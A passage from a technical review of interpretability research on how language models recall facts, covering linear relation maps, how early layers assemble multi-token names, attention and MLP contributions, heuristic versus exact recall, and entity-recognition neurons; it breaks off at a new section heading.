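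Different relations share some neurons. The mother and father relations shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though many of the same people appear in both relations. Occupation and sporting position shared 297, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 11. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport also damaged answers about their playing position, but the reverse did not hold. In the smaller model, accuracy on mothers improved when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. Many of these effects differed between the two model sizes, so they probably reflect the particular model more than any fixed connection between the relations.

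### Does the model use what a probe can decode?

A linear map might find information that plays no part in the model's answer. For the relations with good linear maps, Hernandez and colleagues have evidence against this. They calculated how to change the Miles Davis vector so that the map's output moved from "trumpet" to "guitar", using an approximate inverse of the matrix:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

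They added this change to the vector and let the rest of the model run normally. For the relations they compared in detail, the edit changed the answer about as often as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's. The directions the map identifies therefore affect the output.

For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the linear map correctly predicted the model's answers. Pushing a vector towards another subject can work even when the map misses much of what normally happens, so successful edits don't prove that the map fully describes the process.

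A model can also carry a decodable attribute without using it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The model almost always repeated the falsehood and gave the true answer 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. The attribute was available at the subject, but something later in the network made the model say "Oslo".

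The same kind of edit worked in the OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues tested, at least for relations whose facts were common in the training data. Two of the 2026 studies don't include a comparable test on pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues intervened only in their toy models, and Rohweder and colleagues describe their main result as correlational. Both studies provide evidence about what the subject's vector contains, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish the geometric theory.

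### Separate kinds or a gradient?

Different relations use partly different components. The neurons they use overlap to varying degrees, and related relations tend to share more of them.

An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that the linear maps overlap too. Each map has a part that depends on the subject and a constant part. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, they swapped the subject-dependent parts of the capital and largest-city maps. The capital map gave the right answer for 12 countries before the swap and 12 after, while the largest-city map went from 12 correct answers to 8. For 24 athletes, a similar swap between sport and playing position changed the number of correct answers by no more than two. The constant part alone never gave the right city, so the correct answers needed both parts.

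In these cases, the constant part largely determines which question the map answers, while the subject-dependent part supplies information about the subject that is useful for both questions. The subject-dependent parts aren't fully interchangeable, since maps that borrowed theirs from a question about currency got only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities right. The researchers couldn't run a useful test on mothers and fathers because the original maps almost never produce the right name.

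The faithfulness scores in OLMo-3-7B seem to vary mostly gradually. For 25 of the 28 relations, they range from 30% to 100%, with no gap between neighboring scores larger than 8 percentage points. The known predictors, such as training frequency and the prominence of the answer, also vary by degree. If the model used a linear process for some relations and a completely different one for others, the scores would probably form two clusters.

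The relations for fathers, mothers and CEOs are the exception, scoring 5% to 7%. The model could recall these facts through a separate process that no linear map captures. But the scores could also be near zero because a map estimated from eight examples can't pick out one name among hundreds, even if the model's process is much the same as for other relations. Training a map on many more examples of these three relations, then testing it by editing the subject's vector, would help decide between these explanations. For now, the evidence supports a gradient, with overlapping components and a largely shared sequence of steps, more than a division into distinct mechanisms.

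## How does a model put together a name made of several tokens?

Hernandez and colleagues computed their linear maps from the vector at the last token of the subject's name, and most other recall studies use the same position. This approach relies on that vector identifying the whole subject, although the last token may be only a fragment of the name. Phi-2, a small open model, splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and "t" alone does not suggest a mathematician.

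Capitalization can also change how a name is split. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that Llama-2-7B splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. To recall facts about the islands from either form, the model has to combine the tokens into a representation of the same place, a process researchers call detokenization.

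### Signs that early layers rebuild words

The term "detokenization" dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons in early layers that respond to the last token of a split word or of a famous person's name. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed detokenization as the first of four stages of processing. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the middle layers did little harm to the models' predictions, but removing the first layer severely damaged them. Early layers also attended most to nearby tokens.

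Both findings fit the proposal, but neither shows a model putting a word together. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and that role would be enough to explain the damage from deleting it. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally handles as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then searched the model's input embeddings for the one closest to the vector at the last token. At layer 15, this was the original word's embedding in more than 80% of cases. For words with a typing error, the figure was about 40%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a similar effect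 when models receive text one character at a time. In every model tested, a substantial share of the usual tokens could be recovered from the hidden states.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the last token's vector, using a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the word. The model may not recognise those words as units, or the vector may represent them in a form this prompt can't extract.

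Another experiment tested whether the model recognises words or only common sequences of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last token, but with only 61% accuracy using the vector at the token before it. The model therefore distinguishes the two mainly once the word is complete.

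As the vector at the last token comes to represent the whole word, it seems to lose information about the individual tokens. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the vector at one position, which token was there and which tokens were nearby. At the last token of CounterFact subjects, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes would soon become much worse at identifying both "Star" and "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". The drop also occurred at the last token of words split into several tokens and of names in Wikipedia articles, but not at the earlier tokens of a subject.

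This similarity is good evidence that models process names and split words in similar ways in early layers. But the drop is a poor detector of individual names. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out units from Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

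### What attention and the MLPs contribute

Kaplan and colleagues describe detokenization as two steps. In the first two or three layers of Llama-2-7B, the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, and in later layers this attention falls by up to 90%. The MLPs then add a representation of the whole word. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, found in only about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

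They also tested whether recall depends on this step, using prompts about a country's capital. The model answered 95% of the prompts correctly when the country's name was a single token and 88% when it was split into two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. Recall therefore seems to depend on the assembled name, though an MLP output that matches "France" may also carry information about Paris, which could explain some of the drop.

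Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly. They also split single-token words in two, and they measured success with a score called canonicity. In Llama-2-7B it is

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{30}_{\text{last piece}},\; x^{30}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

The score is the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at the word's last piece and the vector for the intact word. Splits with higher scores change the model's predictions less. For the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changes the predictions. But if the pieces are "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

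The researchers then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. For example, "po" and "or" give a vector close to that of "poor" (0.91), while "err" and "or" give one much less like that of "error" (0.48). Since the last piece is the same, any difference at its position must come from the first piece, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result towards "poor". Across such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so this is the second layer.)

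Other pairs shared the first piece. For example, the model reconstructs "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but reconstructs "food" badly from "fo" and "od". Here, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal that depends on the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position.

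Three heads carry most of the attention signal, and their outputs bear little resemblance to the whole word's embedding (the average cosine similarity is 0.053). The signal matters much more for split words than for ordinary text. When the researchers copied the same attention output between pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

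The two studies disagree about how the MLP contributes. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the word from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output. That argument is weak because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. The smooth change shows how the rest of the network responds to the scaled output, and it could occur even if the MLP had used a lookup.

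### Longer words and other models

Words with more tokens take more layers to put together, but not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter measured the earliest layer at which the vector at the last token contains enough information to close 80% of the gap when only the first token differs. In Llama-2-7B, this happens by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words.

The intermediate tokens help pass along information from the first token. Replacing the vectors at all the intermediate positions with those from a failed run reduced canonicity by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. The intermediate tokens were the same in both runs, so the loss must come from information that those positions had received from the first token.

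The division of labour between attention and MLPs appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but the number of layers involved varied widely.

| Model | Position encoding | Layer reached, two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
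| OPT-6.7B | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The pattern follows how a model represents token order. Rotary encoding and ALiBi make the distance between two tokens directly available to attention, whereas learned encoding gives each position its own vector. Busigin and Pinter suggest this is because a head with access to distances can pick out the preceding token in one step, while models with learned encoding first have to work out which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation.

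These depths matter for interpreting causal tracing. GPT-2 XL finishes assembling words of three or four tokens by layer 14 or 17, close to layer 15, where Meng and colleagues found their largest effect at the last subject token. Adding noise to the subject's tokens disrupts both the assembly of the name and the recall of facts about the subject, and a clean vector can restore both. If names take about as long to assemble as split words, part of the peak in GPT-2 XL may come from restoring the name. In GPT-J, assembly finishes much earlier, so it should overlap less with the causal tracing peak.

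### Are names like artificially split words?

Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have one. This excludes most of the names in recall experiments. A name like Mandelbrot has no single-token form, so the model has seen it only as several tokens. The model has learned a good representation of "table" from the intact word, and splitting the word artificially tests whether the model can recover that representation from tokens that rarely appear together. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether names go through the same process.

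The model's weights offer some evidence about names. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 small without running the model on any text. In that layer, each input is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$, so the attention score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ splits into separate terms:

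$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j} + \dots$$

Here $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales each vector. The first term depends only on which two tokens are involved. The next two depend only on their positions, and together they favour nearby tokens.

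For one head, the first term gives high scores to pairs of tokens that belong together. When the current token is "iens", the highest-scoring of all 50,257 tokens is "sap", as in "sapiens". When it is "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, the head's scores separated pairs that occur together in web text from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

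This shows that the model can use the attention step for full names as well as for fragments of words. But the finding covers only one layer of a small model, and attending to "Michael" is just the start of identifying Michael Jackson. Kamoda and colleagues also note that the head should attend to the preceding token only when the two belong together, but they don't explain how the model turns this attention off for unrelated tokens.

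The evidence for the MLP step is even weaker. Nobody has yet used paired patching to show that an early MLP combines the parts of a name the way it combines the parts of "folder".

### Does the last token hold the whole name?

If detokenization works for names, a model should be able to write out the full name from the vector at its last token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this on names from a standard labelled news dataset. About 87% of the names had at least two tokens, and the median was three. For each layer, the researchers trained one extra input vector that prompts the model to write out a name. They then gave the model only this trained vector and the vector from the name's last token.

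The best models, including Phi-2 and Pythia-6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Vectors from the middle layers worked best. To check that this ability was specific to names, Morand and colleagues trained new prompting vectors for random three-token sequences that ended at the end of a word. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these sequences.

However, the 65% overstates how much the layers assemble names, because Phi-2 could already reproduce 33% of names from the last token's raw embedding, before any layer had combined it with the rest of the name. Some of these names consist of a single token, and in others the last token is probably enough to identify the name. The increase from 33% to 65% is the better measure of what the layers add.

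A name's frequency in training data mattered more than its length. The last token of a common name usually contained enough information to reproduce the whole name, even a long one, but the last token of a rare name often did not. This fits the idea that the model learns frequent names as units. Many recall datasets favour famous subjects, so experiments on them may overstate how well the last token represents subjects in general.

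When Morand and colleagues also supplied the original text, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names. It could copy them from the context, so this figure doesn't measure what the vector contains. Copying wasn't trivial, because the model had to find where the name began and ended, and it reproduced only 19% of random three-token sequences. The researchers conclude that models don't generally store a complete name at its last token, since they can retrieve the spelling from the earlier tokens when necessary.

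But a model doesn't need the spelling of a name to recall facts about the person or place it refers to. The test counts "Yangon" as a failure for "Rangoon", another name for the same city, and "John Major" as a failure for "Major", although the vector identified the right subject in both cases. In other failures, the model produced "GLIS" for "IGLS" or "Hlad" for "Lahd", which suggests that it had kept the letters or pieces but lost their order. Others were plausible names of the wrong person, such as "Carlo Mazzone" for the footballer Roberto Mancini. An exact-match score treats all of these alike, though only the last kind would clearly lead to the wrong facts.

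This may help explain why Hochman and colleagues rarely found a readable full name along the paths that models use for recall. It also helps reconcile these results with token erasure. A model can still write "Star Wars" from a vector that has lost any simple trace of the tokens "Star" and "Wars", if the vector identifies the film and the model has learned its title. However, the two studies used different models, and a linear probe could miss token information that the model can use.

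Different vectors work best for spelling a name and for recalling facts about its subject. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens helped Phi-2 reproduce names, especially at the embedding layer, where the score rose from 33% to 51%. But when Morand and colleagues trained linear maps from landmarks to their countries, averaging gave worse results than using the last token alone. Earlier tokens seem to add spelling information that the last token lacks but dilute its information about the subject. This supports the usual practice of using the last token in recall studies, even though it often doesn't contain the whole name.

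### Early attention or early MLPs?

Detokenization requires attention at the last subject token, whereas the standard account of recall emphasises the MLPs there. Choe and colleagues compared attention and MLPs in seventeen models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly. They first repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. Restoring early MLP outputs had the larger effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but restoring early attention had the larger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it.

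Next, they repeated Meng and colleagues' test of freezing the attention or MLP outputs at their noised values. The table shows how much of the restoring effect disappeared when they froze each module's outputs at the layers where that module's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Module with the larger effect when restored | Effect lost without clean attention | Effect lost without clean MLP |
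|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | early MLPs | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | early attention | 0% | 84% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when they disrupt one attention layer. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and measured the attributes rate, counting near-synonyms as matches. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention caused a large drop in this rate.

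They conclude that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but the results support only a weaker claim, that early attention contributes more in these models than in GPT-2 XL or LLaMA-3.2-1B. Qwen's MLPs still look essential in the second test, and Park and Jo found the usual early MLP site in Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern also varies within model families. Early attention clearly contributed in GPT-2 Large, and removing it caused a marked drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

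Name assembly may explain the difference between the model families. If Qwen relies more on attention to combine the pieces of a name, then removing early attention would leave the MLPs with an incomplete subject, and the attributes would disappear even if attention stored none of them. To test this, Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts with single-token subjects and repeated the causal tracing. The difference remained, so name assembly can't be the whole explanation. They didn't report the five-layer removal for these prompts, so name assembly may still account for part of that result.

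It is unclear what early attention does for a single-token subject. The name has no earlier tokens to read, so any clean information about the subject in the attention output must come from the subject's own token. Attention may then be transforming that token's vector, much as an MLP does. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, tokenizers and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the two groups. Position encoding doesn't either, since GPT-2 XL uses learned positions and the LLaMA models use rotary encoding, yet both rely on early MLPs. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built from, which suggests that the pattern arises in the original training and largely persists through later training.

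In all four models, restoring vectors at the first relation token, directly after the subject, also had a larger effect with single-token names than with longer ones. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model can build up information about the subject over several positions when the name is long, but has only one position for a single-token name and so continues building at the next word. That word may also help settle which subject an ambiguous name refers to, or differences between the two sets of prompts could be responsible. Whatever the cause, a study that measures only the last subject token will miss more of the recall process when names are short.

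## Does a correct answer always mean that a stored fact was recalled?

A model can put a name together correctly and still have learned almost nothing about the person. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where she was born, or only that her name sounds Swedish. The founding studies of recall selected prompts that the model answers correctly, so they treated both cases as recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues tried to separate the two cases in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024).

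### Sorting answers by their likely origin

Saynova and colleagues built a PrISM dataset for each of three models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They sorted each model's predictions with three tests. The first was whether the model was completing a fact at all, which ruled out predictions such as "the". The second was whether the model was confident, which they tested using several wordings of the same query for each subject, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one.

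The third test looks for shortcuts, or heuristics, that could produce the answer without any knowledge of the subject:

- Prompt bias means that the model favours the answer whoever the subject is. The researchers replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the answer was in the top ten.
- Person-name bias means that the name alone suggests the answer. They prompted the model with "[name] is a common name in the following country:" (or city) and again checked the top ten.
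- Lexical overlap means that the answer repeats part of the subject, as when the model completes "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim".

These checks show only that a shortcut was available. A model that associates Lindgren's name with Sweden could also have memorised the birthplace. The researchers therefore added conditions on the subject, using Wikipedia page views from 2019 as a rough guide to what a model has memorised.

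| Class | Subject | Prediction | Samples for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | real, more than 1,000 page views | correct, confident, no shortcut found | 1,322 |
| Heuristic recall | invented | confident, exactly one kind of shortcut found | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | real, no more than 1,000 page views | right type of answer, top three for one wording only | 3,282 |
| Generic text | opening words of a Wikipedia sentence | continuation is not a fact | 1,000 |

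For example, name bias leads GPT-2 XL to predict that the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi is a citizen of Japan, and prompt bias leads it to predict that the invented Balo Windhair is a citizen of Canada. It also guesses incorrectly that the little-known Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia, when the correct answer is Berlin.

### How the classes differ inside the model

Causal tracing showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the final position mattered most. No site was decisive for heuristic recall, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. Results from the two Llama models led to the same conclusions.

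Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL also separated the classes. The table shows the approximate maximum fall in the prediction's probability when the knockout blocked the final position from attending to the subject or to the other tokens.

| Class | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristic recall | no fall | 20% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
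| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

The heuristic row combines two opposite effects. Blocking the subject clearly raised the prediction's probability in cases of prompt bias, but slightly lowered it in cases of name bias. The rise makes sense if the name had been making the prompt's usual answer less likely. The small fall is harder to explain, because a guess based on a name should depend heavily on that name. Information about the name may still have reached the prediction through the words after it.

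The rise also occurs with real subjects and correct answers. When Saynova and colleagues added noise to the subjects of CounterFact prompts, the right answer became more likely in 22 cases, and their filters had flagged 18 of these for prompt bias. One pattern was "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

In the heuristic cases, the answer seems to come mainly from the MLPs at the final position. This fits the additive account, in which those MLPs and the relation heads make a whole category of answers more likely regardless of the subject. If the subject contributes little, the model can output whichever answer the rest of the prompt makes most likely.

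But the classes differ in more than their likely mechanism. Every heuristic subject is invented, every exact-recall subject is real and fairly popular, and only the exact-recall answers have to be correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a model uses a shortcut for a real person. GPT-2 XL's exact-recall samples also cover only 191 facts. The tracing results also vary with the model's confidence, as the final position had larger effects for low-probability predictions.

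Causal tracing results for individual prompts also overlap across classes more than the class averages suggest. A small classifier given only these results identified the right class for about 73% of GPT-2 XL's samples, compared with 25% expected by chance. But it labelled 52 of 250 exact-recall samples as heuristic.

Name bias may also depend on how a question introduces the name. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared invented names with common real names in five languages, using questions that reached a fact indirectly through context. Real names and their origins had mixed effects, with no systematic pattern.

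### Why an average can describe no prompt

Suppose half the prompts in an experiment involve exact recall and half involve prompt bias. The invented numbers below show how the answer's probability changes when a researcher blocks attention to each part of the prompt.

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Relation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | −80% | −20% |
| Prompt bias | +10% | −60% |
| Average | −35% | −40% |

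The model doesn't rely about equally on the subject and the relation in either group, although the average suggests that it does. The average also doesn't show that blocking the subject makes the answer more likely in half the prompts.

Averages of raw probabilities can also overrepresent confident answers. If noise lowers one answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10, and restoring a vector recovers half the loss, the measured effect is 0.40. For a guess that falls from 0.06 to 0.02, even complete recovery gives an effect of 0.04. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the probability lost to noise. This weakened the peak at the last subject token in a mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, but the mixture still reproduced the standard result, even though two-thirds of its samples came from classes that don't show that peak by themselves.

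This makes the original averages harder to interpret, especially since the filters flagged 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. But this finding doesn't prove that the standard result came from such a mixture.

### Does the model recognise the subject?

In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL made a confident prediction about an invented subject, but the filters detected no shortcut. One such subject was "Nina Schopenhauer", whose field the model gave as philosophy, perhaps because it confused the name with Arthur Schopenhauer's. A model can therefore answer with a real association that belongs to someone else.

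In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They called a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some directions were active at the last subject token almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same directions distinguished known from unknown subjects among basketball players, films, cities and songs, and those that did so best were in the middle layers.

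To test what a direction $d$ does, they added a multiple of it to the model's vector:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

In the chat version of the smaller model, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every question, and removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding it also reduced the attention of heads that normally carry the subject's attributes to the final position. Recognizing a subject may therefore help control whether the model extracts its attributes. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so these tests are better evidence of what the direction can do than of how much it matters in ordinary use.

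Current models also misrecognize names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave models slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated 66.0% of these names as the famous person's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated 95.3% that way. When the names were invented, Sonnet claimed to know the person only 5.1% of the time and Gemini 19.9%. A slightly altered name may be a harmless typo, but if it is another person's real name, the model could recall accurate facts about the wrong person.

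### Neurons tied to single entities

Recognition could be more specific than a general signal that a subject is familiar. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for MLP neurons that respond to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. They used 200 popular entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured each neuron's activation $z$, relative to its usual level, and ranked the neurons by

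$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores highly if it activates strongly and consistently across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

The researchers then multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. For the neuron linked to Barack Obama, a factor of −3 cut a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a similar test. A negative factor reverses a neuron's output rather than just switching it off, so the test shows that the neuron can disrupt recall but exaggerates how much recall normally depends on it.

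Another experiment tested whether one neuron could stand in for a name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated the chosen neuron at X. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five tokens included a correct answer when the question contained the real name. With the named entity's neuron active, the top five included a correct answer for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average vector alone.

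This is strong evidence that some neurons can give access to facts about an entity. But the 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers used only neurons that had passed the first test and chose the best activation strength for each entity. They acknowledge this, and also that the search may miss entities that several neurons represent together.

The effect is much weaker in some other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 5 of the 40 neurons that passed the suppression test also passed the injection test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 did. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities.

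It is also unclear whether each neuron represents an entity or a word. The search found the same neuron for Obama under most misspellings, and the same neuron for Paris in several languages, which supports the entity view. But Japan shares its top neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activation at the last token, so these neurons may represent the word instead.

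### One name for several entities, several names for one

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models separate entities that share a name. In Llama-2 7B, vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8. Between those layers, a measure of how well the vectors group by entity rose from 0.38 to 0.87 for ambiguous names, and from 0.30 to 0.81 for entities with several names.

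The researchers repeated each sentence and took the name's vector from the second copy, so that the vector could include context from the whole sentence. In a prompt that begins "Georgia is", the vector at the name has no such context. Later positions would then have to resolve which Georgia is meant, or the model may favour the more common one.

Names can also mislead a model when the context alone is enough to answer correctly. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked a Qwen model whether two descriptions from the history of the Mongol world referred to the same person. With the names hidden, the model was right 94.44% of the time. With the names restored, it made 13 errors, each time judging two different people to be the same person. It had judged 10 of those 13 pairs correctly when the names were hidden.

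The opposite problem occurs when a model fails to connect two names for the same entity. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B where organisations were founded or had their headquarters, using several names for each organisation. On average, the most frequent answer accounted for 71% of responses when an organisation's names looked similar, but 39% when they looked very different.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 13 models. Switching to a spelling variant changed whether the answer was correct less often than switching to an alias or abbreviation. For instance, Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

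They also counted how often each entity and each name appeared in training text. Pythia-12B's accuracy on alternative names rose with the entity's total mentions, even when they controlled for the name's own frequency (a partial correlation of 0.146). The name's own frequency had a smaller independent association with accuracy (0.064). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that a model can use some of what it learned under one name when it encounters another.

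### Does popularity change the mechanism?

Popular subjects usually have more stored associations, and these produce both correct and incorrect answers. Cheang and colleagues divided LLaMA-3-8B's answers into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% were correct, 1% were errors that relied strongly on the subject, and 94% were errors that did not. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

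For errors that didn't rely on the subject, the vectors at the name were up to about 5% shorter than for correct answers. The vectors at the final position were also more alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 for correct answers. This suggests that when the subject contributes little, the shared wording of the prompt largely determines the final vector.

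A weak contribution from the subject doesn't necessarily mean the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% from the least-viewed. Reasoning first raised these figures by 11.3 and 20.1 percentage points. The preceding text may have helped the model infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

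Page views are only a proxy for what a model saw in training. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that accuracy correlates more closely with the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer than with page views. The effect of popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity. It finds that GPT-5.4 recalled more facts about popular entities but with lower precision, while Llama 4 Scout recalled few facts at every level of popularity.

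A difference in strength alone can produce opposite knockout results. Suppose Canada and Norway are the only possible answers, and a prompt about citizenship adds 2 to Canada's score and 1 to Norway's. A famous Norwegian's name adds 3 to Norway's score, while an obscure Norwegian's name adds 0.5.

| Subject | Score for Norway | Score for Canada | Model's answer | Its probability | Its probability with the name blocked |
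|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 4 | 2 | Norway | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Obscure | 1.5 | 2 | Canada | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Blocking the name makes the famous person's answer much less likely, as in exact recall, and the obscure person's answer more likely, as in prompt bias. Yet the model adds up the same two contributions in both cases. The opposite results in PrISM therefore don't establish that the model has separate mechanisms for recall and guessing.

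Popularity probably acts mainly by changing how strongly the subject contributes, which can decide whether the subject or the prompt determines the answer. But the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 reduces the attention of extraction heads, which suggests that recognition may also act as a switch. To test this, researchers could train models on the same person with different numbers of mentions, then measure whether attention to the name rises steadily or jumps once the model recognises the person.

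## Does it matter whether the subject or the relation comes first?

A model can combine the subject and the relation only once both have appeared in the prompt. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", this first happens within the name. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", it first happens later, within the words that express the relation. The model may therefore retrieve "German" at different positions in the two prompts, even though they mean the same thing.

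### The two prompts, position by position

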